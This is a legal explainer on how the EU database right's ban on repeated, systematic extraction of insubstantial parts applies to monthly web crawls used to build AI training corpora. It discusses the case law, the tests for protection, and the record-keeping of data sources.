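# Repeated Small Extractions under the EU Database Right: Assessing Web-Crawled Training Corpora and Recording Their Sources

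## What the database right protects and what a web crawler takes

The database right is a European Union legal protection for collections of information that took a lot of money or work to put together. *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996), known as the Database Directive, created it. The right lets the maker of a collection stop others from copying all or a substantial part of it and, in some circumstances, from repeatedly copying small parts. Lawyers also call it the sui generis right (Latin for "of its own kind") because its conditions and term are separate from those of copyright.

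The rule on small parts matters to anyone who trains AI models on text from the web. Suppose a job site holds 100,000 advertisements. A web crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them, saves 3,000 advertisements each month. After a year it has made 36,000 copies. These cover only 3% of the site if the crawler saved the same advertisements every month, but 36% if it saved different ones each time and the site stayed the same size. If 3% is too little to infringe on its own, the year's total can still infringe, though the monthly figure alone isn't enough to determine whether it does.

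The European Court of Justice has already ruled on a dispute over job advertisements, in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a website with a database of advertisements from employers. Melons ran a job search engine that copied and indexed the content of such sites on its own server, then showed users links to the original advertisements along with details like the job title and place of work. The Court held that a database maker can prohibit this if it deprives the maker of income needed to recover the investment in the database. But the ruling dealt with copying all or a substantial part of a database, and the monthly crawler never takes that much at once.

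### Why the EU created the right

The European Union's main reason for the database right, given in the Directive's preamble, was that making a database takes considerable human, technical and financial resources, while copying one costs a fraction as much. A rival who copies can therefore undercut the firm that made the database, so fewer firms will make them. The European Union also cited a "very great imbalance" between investment in databases in Europe and in the largest producing countries elsewhere.

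Most interested parties at a 1990 hearing preferred to protect databases through copyright, according to Beunen (2007) in *Protection for databases*. In 1991 the US Supreme Court, in *Feist v Rural*, refused copyright to a telephone directory. An alphabetical list of names showed too little creativity, and the labour of compiling it did not make up for that. The European Commission saw that many commercially valuable databases would fail the same test, so in 1992 it proposed a second right, alongside copyright, against "unfair extraction".

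Unlike the final law, that first draft gave ten years of protection, covered only electronic databases whose contents had no copyright of their own, and applied only to copying for commercial purposes. Beunen points out that its articles contradicted one another on whether it covered the copying of small parts. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states legislate, rewrote the right in 1995. It extended the right to non-commercial copying, but limited it to makers who had invested substantially and to the taking of a whole database or a substantial part.

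The same 1995 text introduced the ban on repeated and systematic taking of insubstantial parts. The most natural reading is that the Council added the ban because it had allowed small takings, and without the ban a copyist could have collected an entire database in instalments.

Critics have since complained that the right risks creating monopolies over information and has done little to encourage investment, as Sganga describes in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*. The right also failed to spread as the EU had hoped. A proposal for a world treaty came to nothing, and Boiko (2026), in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union*, notes that the international copyright treaties contain no equivalent. A developer who knows only those treaties, or only US copyright law, could easily overlook the right.

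### The text of Article 7

The European Union defines a database in Article 1(2) of the Database Directive as a collection of "independent works, data or other materials" that are arranged systematically or methodically and that a user can access individually "by electronic or other means". A job site readily fits this definition. Each advertisement makes sense on its own, the site sorts them by field and place, and a visitor can open any one of them at its own address. A film does not fit, because its scenes are parts of one work. Protection under the database right also depends on Article 7, three paragraphs of which are relevant here.

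Paragraph 1 grants the right to the database maker, the person or firm that takes the initiative and bears the risk of investing. This excludes a subcontractor who only builds the database. The maker must show a substantial investment, meaning significant money, time or effort spent on obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It can then prevent others from taking the whole or a substantial part of them. A part can be substantial because of its volume relative to the whole database or, even if it is small, because it represents a large share of the investment.

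Paragraph 2 defines the two acts that the maker can prevent. Extraction is the permanent or temporary transfer of contents to another medium, "by any means or in any form". Re-utilisation is making contents available to the public, for example by distributing copies or transmitting them online. A crawler extracts contents when it saves a page to disk, and a firm re-utilises them when it posts the resulting dataset for download.

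In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2004), a dispute over a bookmaker's use of horse-racing data, the European Court of Justice held that consulting a database is neither extraction nor re-utilisation. A maker who puts a database on the open web cannot object when people consult it, but keeps the right to stop them from extracting a substantial part. A crawler's operator therefore cannot answer a claim by saying that the page was public or that it had no commercial purpose. The Court treated commercial purpose as irrelevant to whether an act falls under Article 7.

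Article 7(5) contains the rule for the monthly crawler. It forbids "repeated and systematic extraction and/or re-utilization of insubstantial parts" of a database's contents if the acts either conflict with the normal commercial use of the database or unreasonably harm its maker's legitimate interests. The taking must be both repeated and systematic, but the text sets no period over which to count the takings. The Court has since read the rule as aimed at takings whose cumulative effect tends to rebuild all or a substantial part of the database.

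Article 7(5) limits a freedom that the Directive otherwise protects. Under Article 8(1), a lawful user of a public database may take insubstantial parts "for any purposes whatsoever", and Article 15 voids any contract term to the contrary. A site's terms of use therefore cannot make a single small extraction by a lawful user an infringement of the database right.

Paragraph 2 defines extraction as the transfer "of all or a substantial part" of the contents, and defines re-utilisation in the same way, but paragraph 5 refers to extracting insubstantial parts. Read literally, the two paragraphs together ban taking a substantial part by taking an insubstantial part, which makes no sense. A crawl operator might try to argue that it has never "extracted" anything, since each visit took too little to meet the definition.

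The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in the horse-racing case. It accepted that the wording causes confusion, but held that the size of the taking is a condition for applying paragraph 1, not part of the definition of extraction. On the Court's reading, extraction covers unauthorised appropriation of "the whole or a part" of the contents, so the crawler begins extracting with the first page it saves. Whether that extraction is lawful is a separate question, for which paragraphs 1 and 5 set different tests.

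These paragraphs fit together awkwardly, and national statutes handle this differently. Sganga records that some member states class repeated and systematic small takings as the taking of a substantial part, and that German and Dutch law deal with the two side by side. Beunen notes that the Directive words Article 7(5) as a flat prohibition ("shall not be permitted"), which leaves some doubt about whether a maker can license the conduct at all. The Netherlands and France avoided this problem by including the conduct in the maker's exclusive right, while Italy kept the prohibition.

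The 1996 Directive allowed few exceptions. Member states could permit some extraction for purposes such as teaching, non-commercial research and public security. Articles 3 and 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 later added exceptions for text and data mining, which permit copying for automated analysis under certain conditions. A rightholder can exclude its material from the Article 4 exception by expressly reserving its rights. For online content, this rights reservation must be machine-readable.

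### How the right differs from copyright

One page of a job site can involve several rights with different owners, and clearing one of them does nothing for the others.

| Right | What it covers | Likely holder for a job site | Does copying one advertisement infringe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the item | The wording of an advertisement, if it is original | The employer or the writer | It can |
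| Copyright in the database | An original selection or arrangement of the contents | Whoever designed the selection or arrangement | No, because it does not extend to the contents |
| Database right | The contents, as the product of an investment | The firm that runs the site | Rarely, unless the copying is part of a larger pattern |

The rights differ in the last column because they protect different things. Sganga explains that copyright protects an author's creative contribution, so even a short excerpt can infringe if it carries some of that creativity. The database right protects an investment, and copying one advertisement out of 100,000 does little harm to that investment.

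The database right does not give anyone ownership of facts. The European Union stated in the preamble that the right neither extends copyright to "mere facts or data" nor creates a new right in the individual items. Whether a crawler takes from a database depends on where it gets the items. A crawler that copies vacancies from the job site takes from that site's database, even if it copies only details such as salary and location, in which nobody has copyright. If it collects the same vacancies from the employers' own websites, it takes nothing from the job site's database, even if it ends up with an identical list.

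### From website to training corpus

A corpus is the body of text or other data that a developer assembles to train a model. Developers follow much the same steps to build one from the web, though the order varies. A single job advertisement, say for a nurse in Graz, can illustrate these steps.

1. The crawl starts from seed addresses, a list of web addresses that the operator already knows from earlier crawls, site maps or links.
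2. The crawler requests each page, saves the server's reply and adds any new links to its list. It usually caps the number of pages it requests from one site, to avoid overloading the server and to spread its effort across the web. This is one reason why the haul from a given site is often small in any one run.
3. The operator stores everything from the run, with its date, as a crawl snapshot. The next run works from a somewhat different list. The nurse's advertisement may turn up in the March and April snapshots and be missing in May, because the hospital has filled the post.
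4. Software extracts the text, throwing away menus, code and layout. The advertisement loses its place in the site's structure, but its contents survive.
5. Filters remove pages in the wrong language, spam and text of low quality. Filters built with ordinary prose in mind can discard many short listings, so the finished corpus may hold much less of a site than the snapshots do. The crawler has copied the discarded pages all the same.
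6. Another program looks for duplicates and keeps one copy of each. Some teams search only within a snapshot, in which case the March and April copies of the advertisement both stay in.
7. The team merges the snapshots, often with books, code and other sources. Here the monthly 3% portions come together. The share of a database's records that the crawls have copied at least once, counted over all the snapshots used, is the coverage.
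8. Training software converts the text into tokens, short pieces of words that the model handles as numbers, and adjusts the model to predict them. The training machines need copies of their own.

Three actors share this work. The crawl operator runs the crawler and stores the snapshots. The dataset compiler cleans and merges the snapshots into a dataset, and may publish it. The model developer trains a model on the dataset. One company can fill all three roles, but often does not. For example, the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit, publishes snapshots for anyone to download, and many compilers have never sent a request to the sites whose pages they process.

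That distance does not by itself protect a compiler or a developer. The European Court of Justice held in the horse-racing case that extraction does not require direct access to the database, since copying from a copy can harm the maker's investment just as much. Boiko writes that databases frequently end up in training data without clear attribution or adequate payment to their makers, and that enforcement against large-scale automated collection remains highly uncertain.

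A provenance record is a structured log of where each part of a corpus came from, when and how someone collected it, and on what terms. Without one, a developer facing a claim from the job site may not be able to tell whether its twelve snapshots of the site hold the same 3,000 advertisements or 36,000 different ones.

### The order of the assessment

The questions below are in the order a developer, auditor or lawyer would normally ask them. If the answer to the first is clearly "no", the database right needs no further analysis.

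1. Is the site a database that the right protects?
2. Do the repeated small takings add up to something that Article 7(5) forbids?
3. How much of the site have the crawls copied between them?
4. Does the copying harm the maker's investment?
5. Does a text and data mining exception excuse it?
6. Where did the copying happen, and which of the three actors answers for it?
7. Can the provenance record prove the answers?

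## Deciding whether a crawled site is a protected database

The database right covers a site only if the site passes five tests. Its contents must be separate items that a user can look up one at a time, and someone must have invested substantially in collecting, checking or arranging them. The maker must have a sufficient link to the EU, the fifteen-year term must still be running, and the data must not come from a connected product such as a car or a smart meter. An auditor can stop at the first failed test, so they can start with the easiest one to check, which is often the maker's home country. The investment test is the hardest to check, and it decided the leading cases.

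### Separate items that a user can look up

The EU definition of a database is very broad. In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the European Court of Justice interpreted it to cover any collection of materials that keep their value when separated, provided the collection has some method of retrieving each one, such as an index or a table of contents. The collection need not be large, because the directive's final text left out the European Parliament's proposal to require a "large number" of items. At this stage, it does not matter whether the maker wrote the items or gathered them from other people.

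The condition that items keep their value when separated caused difficulty. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq (2005) gave the example of a stock exchange's data feed. Customers buy the feed to analyse blocks of trades over time, so a single trade is worth less to them alone than with the others. If any loss of value disqualified the items, the feed would not be a database.

The European Court of Justice's *Freistaat Bayern v Verlag Esterbauer* (2015) removed most of that difficulty. The state of Bavaria publishes 1:50,000 topographic maps of its whole territory. Verlag Esterbauer, an Austrian publisher, scanned them and extracted the tracks suitable for cyclists, mountain bikers and inline skaters to make its own maps. The publisher argued that a point on a map is almost worthless by itself. A grid reference with the symbol for a church doesn't show whether the church is in a particular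 village.

The Court held that several pieces of information can together form one item, so the item could be a whole cycle track rather than a point. It also held that an item may lose some of its value when extracted from the collection, as long as it still provides useful information to a third party interested in it. The third party can be someone other than a typical reader of the map, in this case the publisher's customers.

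On that reading, most sites that crawlers visit will pass. A forum reply saying only "that worked, thanks" means nothing on its own, but the thread containing it can count as the item. It is unclear whether usefulness as training text would be enough value by itself, since the Court was concerned with information that people read. This will rarely matter, because pages that are useful for training are usually also worth reading. A site that holds only a single novel fails for the same reason a film does.

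### Collecting counts, creating does not

A site that qualifies as a database is protected only if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The European Court of Justice defined these three terms in Fixtures Marketing. Obtaining means seeking out and collecting materials that already exist. Verifying means checking their accuracy, both when the maker builds the database and while the database is running. Presenting means arranging the contents and making each item accessible.

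A job board spends money on obtaining, verifying and presenting its contents. It gets advertisements from employers, removes expired ones and builds a search form. In his non-binding opinion to the European Court of Justice in the CV-Online case, Advocate General Szpunar counted deleting obsolete material as verification and a search mechanism as presentation.

The Directive sets no minimum sum for the investment needed to protect a database. Money, staff and equipment count, and so does effort that can't be quantified, such as intellectual work. The preamble gives compiling several recordings of musical performances on a CD as an example of too little investment.

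The cost of creating the materials does not count towards the investment needed for protection, and the football cases show how much spending this rule can exclude. The English and Scottish leagues drew up fixture lists covering around 2,000 matches a season, and Fixtures Marketing licensed their use outside the United Kingdom. OPAP, which held the gambling monopoly in Greece, used the fixtures for betting without licensing them.

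The Court agreed that a fixture list is a database, since the date, time and teams of a single match are informative by themselves. But it found that none of the leagues' spending counted towards protection. Deciding who plays whom, and when, was part of creating the data. Collecting the fixtures took no particular effort because the leagues had just made them, and checking them only meant changing the entry when the leagues postponed a match. Arranging the list was too closely tied to making it to count separately.

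SCL's *ECJ Delivers Blow to Database Owners*, an early comment from a British society for technology lawyers, summarised the result as no protection where a database is a by-product of the maker's main activity and the investment goes into that activity. The second condition matters because the Court said expressly that a firm which creates its own data can still qualify if it shows a substantial investment in collecting, checking or arranging the data, independent of what it spent on creating them. For example, a shop creates its own prices by setting them, but if it then spent heavily on keeping twenty years of old prices accurate and searchable, that spending could count.

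### The horse-racing database that cost £4 million a year

The horse-racing case was a harder test of the rule because this database maker did collect information from outside. The British Horseracing Board (BHB) governed racing in Britain and kept records on more than a million horses, with about 800,000 new or changed entries a year. The Court of Appeal's *BHB v William Hill* (2005), the English judgment that decided the dispute, puts the database's staff at about 80 and its cost at about £4 million a year. That cost was a little over a quarter of the BHB's total spending. Fees from outside users brought in £1.2 million.

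William Hill, the bookmaker, used the lists of horses running in each race. Each list began with owners entering horses by telephone. One operator typed in the details of each entry, and another checked them against a recording of the call. A computer then tested whether the horse qualified for the race, and eliminated fewer than 1% of entries. The owner later confirmed that the horse would run, and the BHB published the final list the day before the race.

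The European Court of Justice had held in 2004 that all of this was creation, including the checks, because the BHB made them while drawing up the list and not afterwards. Yet *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents of a football fixture list* (2004), the Court's press release on the four rulings, records that the parties had not disputed that the BHB's database was protected. The English judges still had to decide how the ruling affected the lists' protection.

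The BHB's barrister, Peter Prescott, argued that the European judges had misunderstood the facts. He said the BHB gathered the intentions of owners, which existed before anyone rang, and applied fixed rules to them rather than inventing the runners. Every database has rules about what goes in. A list of plumbers in Ealing needs some definition of a plumber and of Ealing, but compiling it still means collecting existing information.

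The Court of Appeal rejected the argument unanimously. Lord Justice Jacob reasoned that the published list differed from the information that went into it, because the BHB's "stamp of authority" turned owners' wishes into the official runners. Only the BHB could do that, so a rival who made all the same telephone calls would still not have the official list. The lists therefore fell outside the right, whatever they had cost. The judgment covers only lists of runners and riders, not the BHB's other records, such as those on individual horses.

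The BHB judgment left a firm that collects what other people have created no worse off than before. The BHB's chairman, Martin Broughton, was therefore too gloomy when he said that it appeared to have "neutered" most existing databases, as the legal news service Out-Law reported.

### Why the line is hard to draw, and why the courts keep it

Critics object that nobody can reliably tell creating data from collecting it. Lord Justice Pill, one of the judges who applied the rule, had some sympathy with this objection. He wrote that he had difficulty understanding how the 2004 judgment used the word "create", and questioned whether it did so consistently. In one key paragraph, the English text uses "creation" for making both the lists and the database, while the French text uses *création* for the lists and *constitution* for the database. Lord Justice Clarke admitted that he had earlier been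 inclined to side with the BHB, and that only the European ruling had changed his mind.

The commentary on Mondaq criticized the rule on different grounds, arguing that the European Court of Justice had said the right exists to promote investment in computer systems, but then defined "obtaining" in terms from before the computer era.

Collecting data is even harder to distinguish from creating it when a machine makes the record. If a weather station records the temperature every minute, one could say that it collects temperatures that already existed or that it creates figures that did not exist before. The 2004 rulings do not clearly rule out either description.

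The distinction between creating data and obtaining it protects competition even where it is blurred. In his opinion for the European Court of Justice, Szpunar explains that leaving the cost of creating information out of the investment test stops its creator from monopolising it. If the British Horseracing Board (BHB) had held a right over its lists of official runners, bookmakers could not have got them from anyone else, whereas a rival job board can get vacancies from the same employers.

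That justifies drawing a line but doesn't make the line easier to find. Jacob's reasoning does suggest asking whether somebody else could, with enough work, have collected the same items independently. If so, the maker's spending on gathering them probably counts, but it probably doesn't if the maker is the only possible source. This is not a formal test, and a sole source can still qualify through independent spending on checking or presentation. But it separates the job board from the fixture list, and it puts the weather readings with the job board, since anyone can put up a thermometer.

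### Whether the maker is established in the EU

Article 11 limits the right to databases whose makers or rightholders are nationals of a member state or habitually live in the EU. A company qualifies if it was formed under the law of a member state and has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, its operations must also have a genuine and continuing link with the economy of a member state. The Council can conclude agreements that extend the right to databases made in other countries.

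This test can rule out protection for a large share of a web crawl with little work. An American company that runs a job site from Chicago has no database right, even if most of its advertisements are for jobs in Berlin. The answer may change if an Irish subsidiary took the initiative and bore the financial risk, because the subsidiary would then be the maker. The phrase "makers or rightholders" also leaves room to argue that a foreign maker gains protection by transferring its database to an EU company. That argument looks weak, since a maker can't transfer a right it never had, but the wording doesn't exclude it.

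### Whether the fifteen years are still running

The right expires fifteen years after the 1 January that follows completion of the database. If the maker publishes the database within that period, the fifteen years run instead from the 1 January after first publication. A site that opened in June 2010 and never changed would have lost its protection at the end of 2025.

Article 10(3) gives a database a new term of protection after a substantial change that amounts to a substantial new investment. Many small additions, deletions and alterations can add up to such a change. A job board replaces most of its contents within months, so if its original investment was substantial, it should easily qualify for a new term.

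A dictionary that first appeared online in 1998, and whose publisher has added words every year since, would be harder to assess. It is unclear whether the additions renew protection for the whole dictionary or only for the newer entries, because Article 10(3) gives the new term to "the database resulting from that investment", which could mean either.

EDRi's *Opinion European Court of Justice* (2004), a comment from a digital rights group, warned that the Advocate General's opinion in the horse-racing and football cases seemed to grant databases perpetual protection. According to Mondaq, Mr Justice Laddie had held in the first English judgment in the BHB case that substantial investment, not alteration, renews the right in a constantly changing database. Swan Turton's *Database protection narrowed*, a law firm's note on the horse-racing ruling, inferred only that an update which is itself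 a substantial investment might start a fresh period of protection.

The 2004 judgments did not settle the point. An assessor should treat a site that someone still maintains as protected, and should expect a dispute over entries untouched for fifteen years. An abandoned site is simpler because its term runs out. In every case, protection depends on the day of copying, so the answer can differ between two crawl snapshots of the same site.

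### Whether a connected product generated the data

Under Article 43 of the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, the database right does not apply to data that come from a connected product or related service within the scope of the Act. A connected product is a device that gathers data about its use or surroundings and can transmit them, such as a car, a tractor or a smart meter. The Act gives users access to such data, and the EU did not want manufacturers to block that access by claiming a database right. Courts also do not need to decide whether a sensor in a device covered by the Act creates its readings or collects them.

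Article 43 is about data from devices, so it will matter for few crawled pages, because most of what crawlers save is text that people wrote. It could matter for a site that publishes readings from home weather stations, or the live status of charging points for electric cars. On a charging site, the status of each charger would come from the device, but staff may have collected the addresses and opening hours by hand. The operator could still argue for protection of the data that did not come from devices.

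The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, and within weeks the EU was planning to amend it. In a draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, the European Commission (2025) named four parts of the Act that needed adjustment: the safeguards for trade secrets, public authorities' access to business data, the rules on smart contracts and the rules on switching between cloud providers. It did not list the database right. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, found that the package did not resolve several of the Act's uncertainties, even where businesses had asked for clarification.

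All this suggests that Article 43 will stay as it is, but a list of priorities in an explanatory memorandum is only indirect evidence of the final wording. In March 2026, the heads of government asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of the year (Council of the EU, 2026). Anyone relying on Article 43 should therefore check the version in force on the date of copying.

### Seven kinds of site

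The table below assumes an EU maker, a term of protection that is still running and no data from connected products, so the result depends only on the contents and the investment. There is a direct ruling only on the fixture list. The other rows apply the same tests by analogy.

| Kind of site | What decides it | Likely result | Settled or arguable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job board | Employers write the advertisements, and the site collects, checks and arranges them | Protected | Arguable, but only on how much the site spent |
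| League's own fixture list | The league creates the fixtures | Not protected | Settled |
| Dictionary | Gathering words and evidence of their use is collecting, but writing definitions looks like creating | Probably protected | Arguable |
| User forum | Users write the posts, and the operator may spend little on obtaining or checking them | Uncertain | Arguable |
| Volunteer encyclopaedia | Volunteers do most of the writing and checking, so it is unclear whose investment counts | Uncertain | Arguable |
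| Public register | The information comes from outside, but the official entry resembles the BHB's official list | Uncertain | Arguable |
| Shop's own price list | The shop creates the prices | Probably not protected | Arguable, though close to the fixture list |

The job board has the strongest claim. The European Court of Justice left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online had invested enough, but Advocate General Szpunar saw no reason at first sight to doubt that it had, since employers supplied the advertisements and CV-Online checked and presented them.

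An English court again refused the database right for football fixtures in the later Football Dataco case, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, even though the leagues' process included a review of the list by both software and people. But the result applies only to the body that sets the fixtures. A sports news firm that gathers fixtures from forty leagues and keeps them up to date is collecting existing material, as is a price comparison site that gathers prices from hundreds of shops.

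Forums and encyclopaedias raise a different problem because unpaid contributors do most of the work. A forum's operator can point to its search function and its moderators, but verification, as the Court defines it, concerns whether information is accurate, and a moderator who deletes insults isn't checking accuracy. Encyclopaedia volunteers do check accuracy, and the Directive counts time and effort as well as money. But the right goes to whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, so an operator that mainly pays for servers may struggle to claim its volunteers' hours as its own investment. The question hardly arises for Wikipedia, since the foundation that runs it is American.

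Whether a public register qualifies for protection is arguable. Companies send in their own details and the registry collects and checks them, which seems to count as obtaining and verifying. But only the registry can make an entry official, and the BHB's lists failed to qualify because of that same feature. The answer often doesn't matter, because Article 1(6) of the Open Data Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1024, forbids public sector bodies to use the database right to prevent re-use of documents that the directive covers. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move the rules on re-using public sector data into the Data Act, so the reference may change.

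Of the seven kinds, the league's own fixture list and, less certainly, the shop's own price list are excluded from protection because of what they contain. The job board remains a candidate. The other four also remain candidates, pending evidence of who spent what. Any of the seven can still be excluded if its maker is outside the EU or its term of protection has expired.

A crawler cannot sort sites this way from the pages it saves. A fixtures page from a league and one from a sports news firm can show the same matches in the same layout, yet perhaps only the news firm has a database right. That depends on where the fixtures came from and how much was invested in gathering them, which the page does not show. An address ending in .de does not prove that the maker is German, and a copyright notice with this year's date does not prove a substantial new investment.

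Some of the missing facts are available elsewhere. EU law requires commercial websites to give the provider's name and address, and web archives can help show when a site first appeared. But the maker's spending is recorded in its accounts, which a crawl operator will normally see only if the maker sues. Unless a site clearly fails one of the tests, it is safer to assume that it is protected and then assess how much the crawls have taken.

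## Deciding whether repeated small takings add up to infringement

If a crawler copies a substantial part of a protected site in one run, the database maker can rely on Article 7(1). The maker needs Article 7(5), the rule on repeated small takings, only when every run stayed below that level. It must then show that the takings were repeated and systematic, and that they either conflicted with a normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudiced the maker's legitimate interests.

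The condition about exploitation and prejudice causes most of the difficulty. The European Court of Justice reads it as requiring the rebuilding of a database, though the wording does not mention this. Some practitioners found that reading odd from the start.

### How large a substantial part is

In the horse-racing case, the European Court of Justice defined an insubstantial part as any part that is substantial neither by volume nor by investment.

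Volume means the amount of data taken, compared with the total in the database. The Court reasoned that if a database cost a lot to make, a large part of its contents will have cost a proportionate amount. Investment means what the maker spent on obtaining, verifying or presenting the particular items the copyist took, however few they are. For example, a family history site might hold 100,000 records, most of them bought cheaply as ready-made files, but have spent half its budget on sending researchers to village archives for the other 800. Someone who copies those 800 records takes less than 1% of the volume but half of the investment.

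The intrinsic value of the data is irrelevant to infringement because the database right creates no new right in the individual items. The Court gave this reason when it rejected the British Horseracing Board (BHB)'s argument that its lists of runners were vital because no race could take place without them.

The Directive sets no percentage for a substantial volume. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in *Zweite Zahnarztmeinung II* (2010) that 10% of a database's data is not enough, according to the official headnotes published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. The headnotes don't include a figure that would be enough. If a crawler saves 3,000 different advertisements a month from a job site with 100,000, its total passes 10% in the fourth month, but nobody can say with confidence in which later month it becomes substantial.

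### Which copying counts towards the total

In her non-binding opinion to the Court in the horse-racing case, Advocate General Christine Stix-Hackl said that an insubstantial part had to be more than an individual piece of data, according to SCL's *Database Right* (2004), a solicitor's summary of the opinion. The Court's definition has no such minimum, so a crawler's takings probably count from the first advertisement.

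The method of copying makes no difference either. In *Directmedia* (2008), the publisher Directmedia based a CD-ROM on a list of about 1,100 important German poems drawn up by a professor at the University of Freiburg. The publisher left out some of the poems, added others and took the texts from its own files. The European Court of Justice held that copying a database by hand is extraction, just as downloading or photocopying it is. It also held that taking an item is still extraction if the copyist critically examines it first.

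That last point also applies to developers who filter what they crawl. A team that keeps only the best-written pages of a site exercises judgement, as Directmedia did. Filtering reduces how much of the site ends up in the corpus, but copying the remaining pages is still extraction.

Looking at a database without copying from it doesn't count towards infringement, however often somebody does it. Fieldfisher's *A day at the races ends in tears*, a law firm's note, describes an English dispute over live betting odds. The data supplier SIS consulted the claimants' odds in the last eight to ten minutes before each race to bring its own odds closer to them. The judge held that SIS had at most consulted the databases, without extracting any part of them. A crawler's operator can't rely on this distinction because the crawler saves each page. Even reading a database on screen can lead to extraction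 if it results in a transfer of contents, according to the summary of Directmedia in IPPT's *Database Rights*, a digest of European rulings.

The copying must also be repeated and systematic. William Hill copied data for every race held, and the Court accepted without further discussion that this met both conditions. A crawler that runs every month should meet them as easily. Its operator might object that the crawler follows links and reaches any given site only by chance. That objection seems unlikely to succeed if the crawler returns on a schedule, but it might if the crawler visited a site only twice in five years.

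Article 7(5) covers making contents public as well as copying them. A compiler that releases a new dataset every month could therefore infringe by publishing a database in instalments, even if another organisation did the crawling.

### Why the takings must tend to rebuild the database

The European Court of Justice treated Article 7(5) as an exception to a lawful user's freedom to take insubstantial parts. It drew the reason for the exception from the Council's 1995 statement, which describes the provision as a safeguard against abuse of that freedom.

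The Court concluded from this that Article 7(5) exists to stop people from getting round Article 7(1). Repeated small takings therefore infringe only if, together, they damage the maker's investment as seriously as a single taking of a substantial part would.

The Court then interpreted the Directive's two alternatives, conflict with normal exploitation and unreasonable prejudice, in the same way. It held that both refer to unauthorised acts that cumulatively rebuild all or a substantial part of the database, or make that much of it available to the public, and so seriously harm the investment in it.

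This reading keeps Article 7 consistent. If 8% of a database is an insubstantial part, a lawful user can copy it in an afternoon without infringing, so it would be strange if copying the same 8% over eight months were an infringement.

The judgment is less clear on whether the copyist must intend to rebuild the database. In the French text, one paragraph concerns takings that would end up rebuilding it, and another concerns conduct that aims to rebuild it. The formal answer at the end concerns acts that tend to rebuild it by their cumulative effect. Requiring intent would favour crawl operators, who usually want a sample of the web and do not plan to reproduce any particular site.

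An operator's claim that it did not intend to accumulate a substantial part of the database is probably a weak defence. The Court's formal answer, which national courts have to apply, concerns the effect of the extractions. The Court also held that a copyist can infringe whether or not it wants to build another database. An operator who knows that each monthly run adds new advertisements from the same site would struggle to argue that the result was an accident.

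### Why William Hill's daily copying was lawful

For each race, William Hill published the names of the horses, the racecourse, and the date, time or name of the race. The Court found no possibility that William Hill could rebuild a substantial part of the BHB's database this way, because each day's data covered only those few details of that day's races, and the BHB had invested nothing in these data beyond the cost of creating them.

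The point about each day's data isn't very persuasive by itself, because any taking in instalments looks small from day to day. But the yearly figures also favour William Hill. The Court of Appeal's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) records 7,800 races and about 80,000 declarations of runners and riders in 2000, while the BHB added or changed roughly 800,000 records each year. Copying every declaration for a year would therefore have been equal to about a tenth of that year's changes, and a much smaller share of the whole database. This comparison is rough, since a declaration and a record may not be the same unit. The European Court of Justice didn't make such a comparison.

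The lack of investment was the stronger reason. Since the cost of creating data doesn't count as investment in the database, William Hill could have copied race lists for decades without taking a part that was substantial in terms of investment.

William Hill's win in the horse-racing case is therefore a poor guide for crawls of a job board, where each copied advertisement reflects a little of the investment that the right protects. A crawl operator can rely on the test that the Court set in that case, but might not win under it as William Hill did.

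### The argument for counting commercial harm

The Court merged the two alternatives in Article 7(5), conflict with normal exploitation and unreasonable prejudice to the maker's interests, and added the requirement of rebuilding. It also replaced unreasonable prejudice with serious prejudice to the maker's investment, which seems harder to prove. The Article itself joins the alternatives with "or", which suggests that either is enough. Someone who read only that text would probably ask whether the copying lost the maker business.

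Stix-Hackl had stayed closer to the text. SCL reports that she would have banned regular takings that prevent the maker from exploiting its database economically. She also objected to measuring volume only as a share of the total, because each item then gets less protection as the database grows. She thought the commercial value of the part should count too, including what the copyist saved by not paying for it.

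The judge in the first English ruling, in 2001, had taken a similar approach. Swan Turton's *William Hill website infringed database right in race information* reports that he gave great weight to how important the information was to William Hill. The BHB won in that court, so the European ruling in 2004 surprised many English lawyers.

Critics included the law firm CMS, whose *Database rights* (2004) called the Court's reading of the rule on repeated takings "very odd". William Hill had been taking the day's race data, the most commercially valuable part of the database, yet the Court found no harm to the BHB's interests as the database's owner. The criticism has some force because race data lose most of their betting value once the race is over, so a maker that can't sell the current day's data gains little if its archive remains uncopied.

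Defenders of the ruling usually argue that it limits monopolies. The barristers' chambers 5RB commented that the decision showed the database right did not have the monopolistic effects some people had predicted. This argument is stronger for the BHB's official lists, which had only one possible source, than for a job board's advertisements.

The official French summary of the judgment weakly suggests that the Court's definition is not exhaustive. In that summary, Article 7(5) covers *notamment* (in particular) takings that tend to rebuild the database, which leaves room for others. But the word is missing from the Court's formal answer, so a database maker would be unwise to base a case on it.

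Makers of databases that change quickly have a better argument, at least in Germany. In April 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered a case about a CD-ROM of customs tariffs. According to the legal publisher Haufe, the defendants had stored the CD-ROM's data on a computer and compared it electronically with their own database to update theirs. The court accepted that taking all the changed data, even once, can amount to taking a substantial part of the database, measured by investment. On this approach, freshness can matter because finding and checking changes costs money, but the price customers would pay for fresh data doesn't count.

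### Both readings applied to four crawls

The table assumes that each site is a protected database, that it collected its contents from others and that no exception applies. The fuel-price site's archive holds twenty years of daily prices.

| Crawl | If rebuilding is required, as the Court held | If commercial harm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different job advertisements every month, from a site with 100,000, to train a model | Likely to infringe once the total is substantial and seriously harms the investment | Infringes only if the site can show lost business or similar harm |
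| The same 3,000 advertisements every month, to train a model | Doesn't infringe | Probably doesn't infringe, since the later copies add little harm |
| Each day's fuel prices, for a free app that shows them to drivers | Too little by volume for at least two years, but arguable by investment | Probably infringes, because drivers can use the app in place of the site |
| Each day's fuel prices, to train a model once a year | Same as for the app | Hard to prove, because the prices are out of date by then |

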